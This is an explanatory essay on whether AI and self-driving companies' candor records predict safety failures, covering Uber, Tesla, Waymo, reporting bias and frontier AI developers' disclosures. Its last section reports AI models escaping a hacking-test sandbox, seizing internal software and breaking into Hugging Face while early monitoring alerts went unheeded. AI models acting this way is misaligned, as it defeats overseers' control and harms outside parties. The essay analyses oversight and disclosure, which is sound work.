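In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also faulted Uber's safety culture, its supervision of operators, and Arizona's weak oversight.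 Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The permit dispute belongs mainly in Uber's compliance record, since the company said openly what it was doing and why. It was still a fairly specific warning. Uber's legal argument relied on operators watching the road, so an overseer could have asked how the company made sure they did. Its supervision of operators was one of the things that failed in Tempe.

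Uber's candor record was also bad by then. In November 2017, it admitted that it had hidden a data breach affecting 57 million people for about a year. Anyone who distrusted Uber's cars because of this would have been right, but the breach had nothing to do with pedestrians or inattentive operators. As with Boeing's door plug, the compliance record was the better guide to where to look for problems.

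### Tesla

Tesla has the most disputed record of the four, and much of it is still unresolved. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into crash reports that Tesla had filed months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 reports and asks whether Tesla failed to report other crashes at all, but it makes no findings. For some of the late reports, Tesla gave an internal data review as the source, so it may have found old crashes and reported them, as Becton Dickinson says it did with its medical devices.

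According to Lambert, Tesla has also redacted the crash description from the public version of 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. This is lawful, and the regulator, NHTSA, can read the full text. In 2026, Tesla released all 17 descriptions of crashes involving its robotaxis. Withholding them had apparently made the cars look worse than they were. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, and at least two happened while a person was driving the car remotely, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

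The most serious allegation concerns a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver was reaching for his phone. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

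Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find data from the crash. The lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer within minutes and confirmed that Tesla had received a copy just after the crash, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. Electrek (2025) calls this a cover-up. One of Tesla's lawyers told the Post that the company had handled the data clumsily but not improperly. The jury held Tesla liable for a defective product and inadequate warnings, so its verdict does not settle whether Tesla hid the data on purpose.

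In another case, over a fatal 2023 collision with a parked fire truck, a judge dismissed a concealment claim but allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed. Tesla then settled on confidential terms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), though settling is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The clearest ruling is about marketing. In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's findings that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly. Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

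In their letter, the senators also make allegations about Tesla's safety statistics, based largely on Reuters reporting. They say Tesla compared crashes in its own cars in which an airbag went off with a broader category for other cars, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. They also say Tesla counted a crash only if its system had been on in the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Both choices would make Tesla's system look safer.

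None of this shows whether Tesla's driver assistance is more dangerous than its competitors'. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, but its cars probably also drive most of the miles. Its crash rate would be almost four times that of the other companies combined if its cars drive 60% of the miles, but less than a third of their rate if its cars drive 95%. Tesla also receives crash data from its cars automatically, so it may learn of crashes that other carmakers would miss.

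### Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

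Outsiders can compare Waymo's crash counts with the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human crash rate is harder to check, because people don't report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate the rest. The comparison between the two also depends on which drivers and roads Waymo counts as comparable. It can't be precise for deaths, because Americans have only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have about three in 270 million miles.

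Waymo has had failures that these figures don't include. The same Fortune article reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

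The 82% figure and the freeway ban can both be fair. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its miles were on other roads, and a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't add to a count of injuries. The senators' letter also cites a report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting, another kind of failure that NHTSA's crash reports don't cover.

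Waymo isn't open about everything either. In 2022, it went to court to stop the DMV from releasing parts of its permit application that it considered trade secrets, and won. Both this lawsuit and Tesla's redactions are lawful ways to protect business information, and a fair candor record would include both.

### What four companies can show

The driverless-car companies provide only weak evidence that candor predicts safety. Waymo is the most open of the four and has the best published safety figures, but if candor and safety were unrelated, the most open company would still be the safest one time in four. Even if researchers could rank all four on both measures, the rankings would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly by luck. Researchers can't rank them because nobody has a reliable injury rate for Tesla, and Uber and Cruise left the business before they had driven enough miles for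 a good comparison.

The products also differ. Tesla sells driver assistance to millions of people who are supposed to supervise it, Uber tested a prototype with paid operators, and Waymo and Cruise ran cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo started years before the others and has a rich parent company, which could explain both its safer cars and its fuller reports.

Safety may also cause candor. A company whose cars rarely hurt anyone has good reason to publish its injury rate, so Waymo's publishing the 82% figure is little evidence of how it would behave if the number were embarrassing. Its handling of recalls and the freeway incidents is a better test of its candor. Similarly, Tesla released crash descriptions that mostly cleared its robotaxis, which is weaker evidence of openness than releasing damaging ones would have been.

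Only Uber was publicly known to have concealed something before its cars had a serious failure, and it is on the list partly because of that failure. One case like this can't show how much more likely a dishonest company is to have a fatal crash. The four records do rule out some simpler claims, such as that an open company won't have failures or that dishonesty always comes to light in time to warn people.

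## How can a record mislead, and how far should it move an estimate of risk?

A driverless-car company that reports every collision, however minor, can look more dangerous than one that reports only the ones bystanders film. This is an example of detection bias, which arises when outsiders find some firms' violations more easily than others' and can lead an overseer who ignores it to trust the wrong developer.

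### The reporting paradox

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital nursing units with good leaders and good working relationships to have fewer medication errors. Among the eight units she studied, the better-led ones had more.

The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the staff surveys, spent a couple of days in each unit talking to nurses and watching them work. He found that nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while those in other units kept quiet about them. One nurse who had made a mistake said she was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Edmondson concluded that the good teams probably reported more errors rather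 than making more.

The number of errors on file depends on how many errors people make and what share they report. A unit that makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them has 16 on file, while one that makes 40 and reports 20% has only eight.

Eight units is a small sample, but a much larger study also suggests that reporting rates are a poor guide to safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns et al., 2015) analyzed 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals. In the year it examined most closely, a hospital's reporting rate had almost no correlation with its death rate (−0.01) or with patients' opinions of their care (0.09). Hospitals reported somewhat more when staff said that management encouraged reporting (0.26), and somewhat less when staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). English regulators were already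 using reporting rates to judge hospitals, and the researchers advised against it.

These results don't show that hospitals with many reports are safer, either. Even the correlation between encouragement and reporting is weak, so most of the variation in reporting must come from something else.

The paradox also seems weaker for serious events, which are harder to hide. In Howell's data, reports of deaths rose slightly with a hospital's death rate (0.16). *The relationships between patient safety culture and sentinel events among hospitals* found that Saudi hospitals with better teamwork and more open communication reported fewer sentinel events, the most serious kind of medical failure. Evidence on medication errors is mixed. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of six studies linked good safety attitudes to fewer errors,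 though some relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened.

Airlines show a similar pattern. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996 and found that those with more nonfatal incidents and accidents had a slightly lower risk of killing their passengers. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents. With so few airlines, chance could easily produce correlations of this size, but the data don't support the common assumption that an airline with many minor mishaps is heading for a major one.

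AI developers face the same problem. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. A developer that kept no transcripts, or didn't work with outside evaluators, could have missed the same break-in and had a cleaner record as a result.

### Misconduct that nobody finds

Unreported misconduct matters more because authorities probably don't find most of it. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much corporate fraud escapes detection by studying the aftermath of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's collapse. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar frauds.

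For example, this scrutiny might have exposed old frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while investigators exposed frauds at 1% of other companies. If the two groups were equally likely to have committed fraud, investigators would normally catch at most a third of frauds, and a smaller share if the extra scrutiny missed some. The economists counted only frauds that began before the scandal, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred those frauds.

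They estimated that about a third of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. From this they calculated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. The economists compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. A more serious concern is that they counted alleged frauds, which companies settled without admitting guilt. If suspicion after Enron also led to weak accusations against Andersen's former clients, then authorities normally catch more than a third of real frauds.

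A company's record can omit serious problems even when the law requires disclosure. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed after the Enron scandal, requires public companies to disclose serious weaknesses in the controls over their accounts. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts and had weak controls when they published the false figures. Only 32.4% had disclosed the weaknesses at the time. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. Some may not have known about the weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure concealment. But larger companies and those that needed to raise money were less likely to disclose, which suggests that incentives played a part.

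### Uneven scrutiny

Companies that regulators watch closely tend to collect more violations. In the 1990s, the FAA watched new and low-cost airlines more closely than established ones. Its *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* points out that the closer scrutiny doesn't necessarily mean the new and low-cost airlines had lower standards, since the FAA may have known less about them.

Scrutiny can also follow an accident. The FAA study cites an analysis of smaller airlines in which those with more enforcement actions also had more accidents, but the analysts couldn't tell which came first. If a crash brings in inspectors who then find years of bad paperwork, the paperwork will look like a warning sign that everyone missed.

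Counting violations per inspection, as the trucking regulator does, removes some of this bias. It doesn't correct for differences in how much inspectors notice, which Feinstein found at nuclear plants, or for inspectors who return to the same plant so often that they stop noticing violations. For AI developers, an overseer would need to know how many of a company's statements anyone had checked against internal data. One omission in 50 checked statements is a better record than one in two, and if a company has no known omissions, that may be because nobody has checked.

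### Deleted entries

Some misconduct comes to light and then disappears from the record. American stockbrokers can ask an arbitrator to delete a complaint from the public FINRA files that Egan and colleagues used. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found 6,660 such requests from 2007 to 2016, equal to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on their merits.

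Brokers who got arbitrators to delete complaints from their records were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to have a new misconduct entry. Had the complaints been baseless, these brokers would have behaved like everyone else, so the deletions removed a lot of useful information. Arbitrators may also have removed some weak complaints, since Egan and colleagues found a higher, fivefold risk among advisers whose misconduct was still on file.

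Deletion may even encourage misconduct. FINRA randomly generates the list of possible arbitrators for each case, so Honigsberg and Jacob could compare brokers who got lenient lists with those who got strict ones. Brokers who won a deletion because of a lenient list later had more allegations than those who lost, although much of the difference came from allegations that they also got deleted.

Regulators use the same files to decide which firms to inspect. In Financial Advisor (2021), the president of an association of investors' lawyers criticized FINRA for also ignoring deleted complaints when it decides which firms must set money aside for future penalties. The association's members represent people who sue brokers, so he has an interest in keeping complaints on file, but the research supports him. Under the same rule, a firm that FINRA classifies as high risk has one chance to avoid setting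 money aside by firing its riskiest advisers within 30 days, which may make the firm safer or may only improve its numbers.

### What a firm disclosed and what it hid

Suppose two AI developers each discover that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons was off for a month. One tells its regulator that week. The other says nothing, and a former employee reveals the fault a year later. The faults are equally serious, and both belong in the developers' safety records. But the prompt report is evidence that the first developer looks for problems and admits them, while the silence suggests that the second may be hiding more. The self-report should therefore improve the first developer's candor record, and the concealment should worsen the second's.

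Records based on penalties can make candid companies look worse than those that stayed silent. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu of 659 companies that corrected their accounts. Of these, 134 had warned investors about weak controls beforehand. After accounting for the size and duration of the errors, among other things, the researchers found that these companies were about 6% more likely than the others to face SEC action, and 15 to 26% more likely to replace a top executive. They suggest that managers who have admitted to weak controls can't easily claim later that they didn't know about them.

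An overseer who treated SEC actions as a measure of dishonesty would therefore mark down some of the more candid companies. This is also a reason for caution about Kedia's study, whose closest measure of concealment was SEC actions.

Some direct evidence suggests that self-reports are a good sign. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that did so later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these companies less, which could by itself have reduced the number of recorded violations. But an earlier version of the research, Toffel and Short (2008), also found fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, a measure that doesn't depend on inspections.

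The earlier version found this improvement only at sites that already had clean compliance records, so an overseer shouldn't let one confession outweigh a long list of violations. Toffel and Short also stress that a signal is informative only if it is too costly for bad firms to fake. A developer gives up very little by reporting a trivial bug, or by confessing the night before a newspaper publishes the story.

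### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how far discovering a concealment should move an estimate of risk. The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers.

Suppose 10% of developers will have a serious failure over some period. This is the base rate, the risk before an overseer knows anything about a particular developer. Suppose also that 60% of the developers that will fail conceal something, compared with 30% of the rest. Concealment is then twice as common among developers that will fail, so its likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2.

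In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such developers, 100 will fail. Of those 100, 60 conceal something, as do 270 of the other 900. If investigators find every concealment, they catch 330 developers, 60 of which will fail. A discovered concealment therefore raises the estimated risk from 10% to about 18%. The remaining 670 have clean records, and 40 of them will fail, so a clean record lowers the estimate to about 6%.

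The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%.

Now suppose that investigators find only a third of concealments, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated for fraud. They catch 20 of the developers that will fail and 90 of the others. A discovered concealment still means a risk of 18%, because 20 out of 110 is the same proportion as 60 out of 330. But with detection this poor, a clean record is nearly worthless as evidence, because 80 of the 890 developers with clean records will fail. A clean record therefore lowers the estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

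Uneven detection makes a record even less informative. Suppose that safer developers let in more auditors, so investigators find two-thirds of the concealments at developers that won't fail and a third at those that will. They catch 180 safe developers and 20 dangerous ones. The risk among those caught is 20 out of 200, or 10%, the same as before anyone investigated. The risk among the 800 developers with clean records is also 10%, since 80 of them will fail.

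| Concealments found at developers that will fail | Concealments found at other developers | Likelihood ratio of a discovered concealment | Risk after a discovered concealment | Risk with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 2 | 18% | 6% |
| One third | One third | 2 | 18% | 9% |
| One third | Two thirds | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Two thirds | One third | 4 | 31% | 7% |

In the last row, investigators focus on the developers that are more dangerous. A discovered concealment then looks like very strong evidence of danger, but half of that strength comes from the investigators choosing well where to look. An overseer who already knows why the investigators chose a developer should not count that information twice.

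The same caution applies to repeated offenses. Two unrelated concealments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together raise the estimated risk from 10% to 31%. If one team left the same test result out of two documents, the second omission would add much less.

A developer that reports a serious fault can still be riskier than it seemed before anyone knew about the fault. Suppose the fault is three times as common at developers that will fail as at others, so its presence alone raises the estimated risk of failure from 10% to 25%. As before, 60% of the developers that will fail hide the fault and 30% of the others do. The rest report it, so reporting has a likelihood ratio of 40/70, or about 0.57. The risk is then 16% for a developer that reported the fault, which is still above the original 10%, and 40% for one that hid it.

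A likelihood ratio of 2 is plausible but far from certain. Trucking companies flagged by the Volpe Center's test crashed a little under twice as often as the others, but most of the flags were for ordinary violations. For a catastrophe with a base rate of one in 1,000, a ratio of 2 would raise the risk to about two in 1,000. That could be a good reason to inspect one developer before another, but it wouldn't prove that the developer's model was dangerous.

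### Old records and new managers

According to the National Law Review, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would give less weight to criminal cases that a company had resolved more than ten years before the conduct under investigation. For civil and regulatory cases, the limit was five years. Past misconduct that involved the same managers would count for more, and prosecutors would also consider whether the old and new misconduct had similar root causes.

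Evidence loses value gradually as it ages, so a fixed cutoff is easy to apply but inaccurate. In Egan's study, a financial adviser's risk of new misconduct was about 18 times the average in the first year after an offense, 7 times in the fifth and 2.5 times in the ninth. On a logarithmic scale, which suits likelihood ratios because they multiply, an offense lost about a third of its evidential weight in four years and two-thirds in eight.

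If developers' records lost predictive value at the same rate as a person's, a concealment that raised the estimated risk from 10% to 18% when new would raise it to about 15% after four years and 12% after eight. The right rate for AI companies could be quite different, since they change much faster than a person does.

Old entries deserve even less weight after a change of chief executive, though Kedia's study of CEOs suggests they still deserve some. New managers can also make a record look worse for a while. Rice and Weber found that companies were more likely to disclose weak controls if they had recently changed their management or their auditor. A burst of bad news after a change of leadership may therefore mean that the company has started to report old problems.

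The age of an incident matters less if nobody has fixed what caused it. A concealment from ten years ago should count almost as much as a recent one if the same people still run the same tests under the same deadlines.

### Sparse records

When failures are rare, one event can transform a record. In 1997, the Air Travelers Association graded airlines by fatal accidents per departure. Barnett and Wang note that an airline with 200,000 flights would get an A if it had no fatal accidents, but an F if it had one that killed a single passenger.

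They suggest asking how often such differences would arise if all the airlines were equally safe. From 1987 to 1996, the risk of death on a USAir flight was about five times that on the other large, long-established American airlines. Had they all been equally safe, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance that one of them would have as large a share of the losses as USAir did. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. The FAA study found similar instability when it ranked eight airlines over three overlapping ten-year periods. A different airline came first in each period, and each of those airlines was in the bottom half in the other two.

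Statisticians deal with sparse records by pulling each estimate toward the group average, which they call shrinkage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders who check developers' safety statements find a serious omission in 5% of them. An overseer could treat every developer as if it began with 40 checked statements, two of which had omissions, and then add its real results:

| Developer's real results | Raw rate of omissions | Rate after shrinkage |
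|---|---|---|
| 1 omission in 4 checks | 25% | 7% |
| 25 omissions in 100 checks | 25% | 19% |
| No omissions in 4 checks | 0% | 4.5% |
| No omissions in 100 checks | 0% | 1.4% |

Four checks barely move the estimate, while 100 move it a long way. The choice of 40 depends on how much developers differ in candor. If they were all about equally candid, as the major airlines seem to have been about equally safe, the number should be much larger, because most of the differences between records would be luck. It should be smaller if some were far more honest than others. Statisticians normally estimate this number from the records of many firms, but there are too few frontier developers for that. An overseer would have to choose it by judgment and check whether a different choice changed the ranking.

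## What is on the record of frontier AI developers, and has it predicted anything?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have short candor records. Courts and regulators have so far added almost nothing to them, so most entries come from journalists, watchdog groups and the companies themselves. An entry counts as proven if an authority has established it or dated public documents leave no doubt, admitted if the company has acknowledged it, and alleged otherwise. People often agree on what a company did but disagree about whether it broke a promise.

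### Late and missing system cards

When a developer publishes a system card late, people use the model before outsiders can read its safety results. TechCrunch reported three such cases in 2025. Gallagher describes a fourth in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises.

| Model | Gap | Status | Company's explanation |
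|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Card three weeks late | Proven | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No card | Admitted | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Card about six weeks late | Proven | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | No new risk evaluation published at launch | Alleged | It ran on a model Google had already evaluated |

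If the allegation is true, the Deep Think case is the most serious. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the update had been running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was false, which is much worse than publishing a card late, but the evidence is circumstantial.

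No similar delay at Anthropic or Meta has attracted much attention. That is weak evidence of how complete their cards are, since a company can publish a card on time and still omit a lot from it.

### Changed and broken promises

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

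Anthropic's change is the best documented, and the company admits it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make such promises alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

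Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, gave a reason that matters more for candor. According to Gallagher, he said the old version put the company under "enormous" pressure to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question. Staff have a strong reason to interpret a test result generously when a bad one would force their company to stop work. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, though he was judging his own company.

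A company that announces it is dropping a promise is being candid, even if the decision is a bad one. The reversal is a reason to give the company's next promise less weight, but it isn't evidence that the company hides things. The Midas Project accuses both OpenAI and xAI of quietly ignoring promises, which would be evidence of that.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk "high". The Midas Project alleged that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were required only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). According to Gallagher, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher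 Steven Adler found the wording clear. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, the lack of evidence for that ability was only weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

xAI published its full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its deadline. The framework barred the company from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. These facts are proven, but xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That is suspiciously close to the limit, although one score just below a threshold could easily be a coincidence.

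### Benchmark claims

Meta's case is the clearest. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked version was tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released publicly ranked far lower. Meta's announcement had called the ranked version experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained the model on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

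OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, found that the version OpenAI released the following April solved about 10%. OpenAI said it had optimized the released version for everyday use, and no one has proven that it intended to mislead. OpenAI had funded the test, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

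In February 2025, xAI published a chart for Grok 3 that left out a competing model's best score. One of xAI's founders replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, and did not deny the omission. Google admitted that it had used typed prompts and still images to make a 2023 video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live video. No similar complaint about Anthropic is widely known.

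### Limits on what staff can say

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI admitted this and dropped the terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. It said it was removing these terms and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

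Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement. In March 2025, an arbitrator barred former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir, which criticizes the company and which Meta calls false. The Future of Life Institute says enforcing the agreement undermines a whistleblowing policy that looks reasonable on paper.

The claims about Google DeepMind and xAI are only allegations. Current and former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company was holding back papers that might help competitors or make its own models look bad. DeepMind said its teams could still publish under its new rules. An xAI engineer said he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post that ranked Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models, but this is his account alone.

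By silencing former employees, these restrictions can make every other part of a company's record look cleaner than it is. Former employees are often the only people outside an AI company who know what it left out. Similarly, a former inspector exposed TEPCO's falsified records.

### California's SB 53 and the missing risk tiers

Most of the promises above were voluntary, but SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, made some of them enforceable in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how well they follow their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

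The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies can choose their own rules and are only required to follow them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This gives companies a reason to promise little. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework to satisfy the law while keeping an older, voluntary policy. Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal framework significantly thinner than its voluntary policy.

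OpenAI's legal framework, published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes three tiers for most of these risks. A model in the top tier for loss of control outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and its developer can't reliably tell whether it is evading control.

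In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, by releasing GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of these risks. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had instead evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. When OpenAI published the legal framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

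OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the company discretion over how it uses risk tiers. It commits OpenAI to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, sets out none for manipulation, and never says that OpenAI will publish a model's tier.

The Midas Project has a stronger case on loss of control. In the same framework, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or elsewhere when it launches a model. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models have no section on loss of control. Unless OpenAI published the assessment elsewhere, it either didn't do one or didn't share it. The omission matters because OpenAI released Astra less than two months after its models had escaped from a test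 environment. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation.

### When models broke into outside systems

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but not in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report what happened in July 2026, and a report would not have been public anyway.

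The first signs came weeks earlier, on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test of its models' hacking ability. Staff investigated and advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on July 5, they found that models had taken control of a piece of internal software, so they took it offline, made some fixes and resumed testing two days later. Models reached the internet again on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave these dates in a technical report on August 26 and admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

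Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion on its own. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's models when they compared evidence on July 20.

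Anthropic then searched its own records and found the break-ins by Claude models described earlier in connection with the limits of testing. The dates of the main incidents were:

| Models | Break-in | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model | July 11–13 | By July 16; traced to OpenAI on July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face found the break-in, and the two companies together traced it |
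| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | From April | Between July 21 and 30 | July 30 | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | After a wider search | Anthropic, while assembling transcripts for METR |

A late report can mean that a company was slow to notice a problem or slow to admit it, and only the second is a failure of candor. Both companies were slow to notice. The break-in by Opus 4.6 went undetected for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three break-ins for about three months. But both did well at promptly disclosing what they had found. OpenAI went public the day after it traced the attack to its models, and Anthropic did so within nine days of starting its review.

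OpenAI was under outside pressure to disclose promptly. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could expect investigators to look for the culprit. Anthropic faced less of this pressure, since nobody outside the company seems to have connected it to the break-ins. Its disclosure is therefore the stronger sign of candor, although OpenAI had by then made the subject front-page news and Anthropic could present itself as following a good example.

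OpenAI's first account was also more favorable to the company than its later one. In its announcement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the alert on July 19 concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The announcement was preliminary, and the alert did lead OpenAI to find out what had happened, so the wording may only have been imprecise. But it gave readers the impression that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. The announcement also didn't mention the alerts on June 27 and July 5, which the public learned about from the August report.

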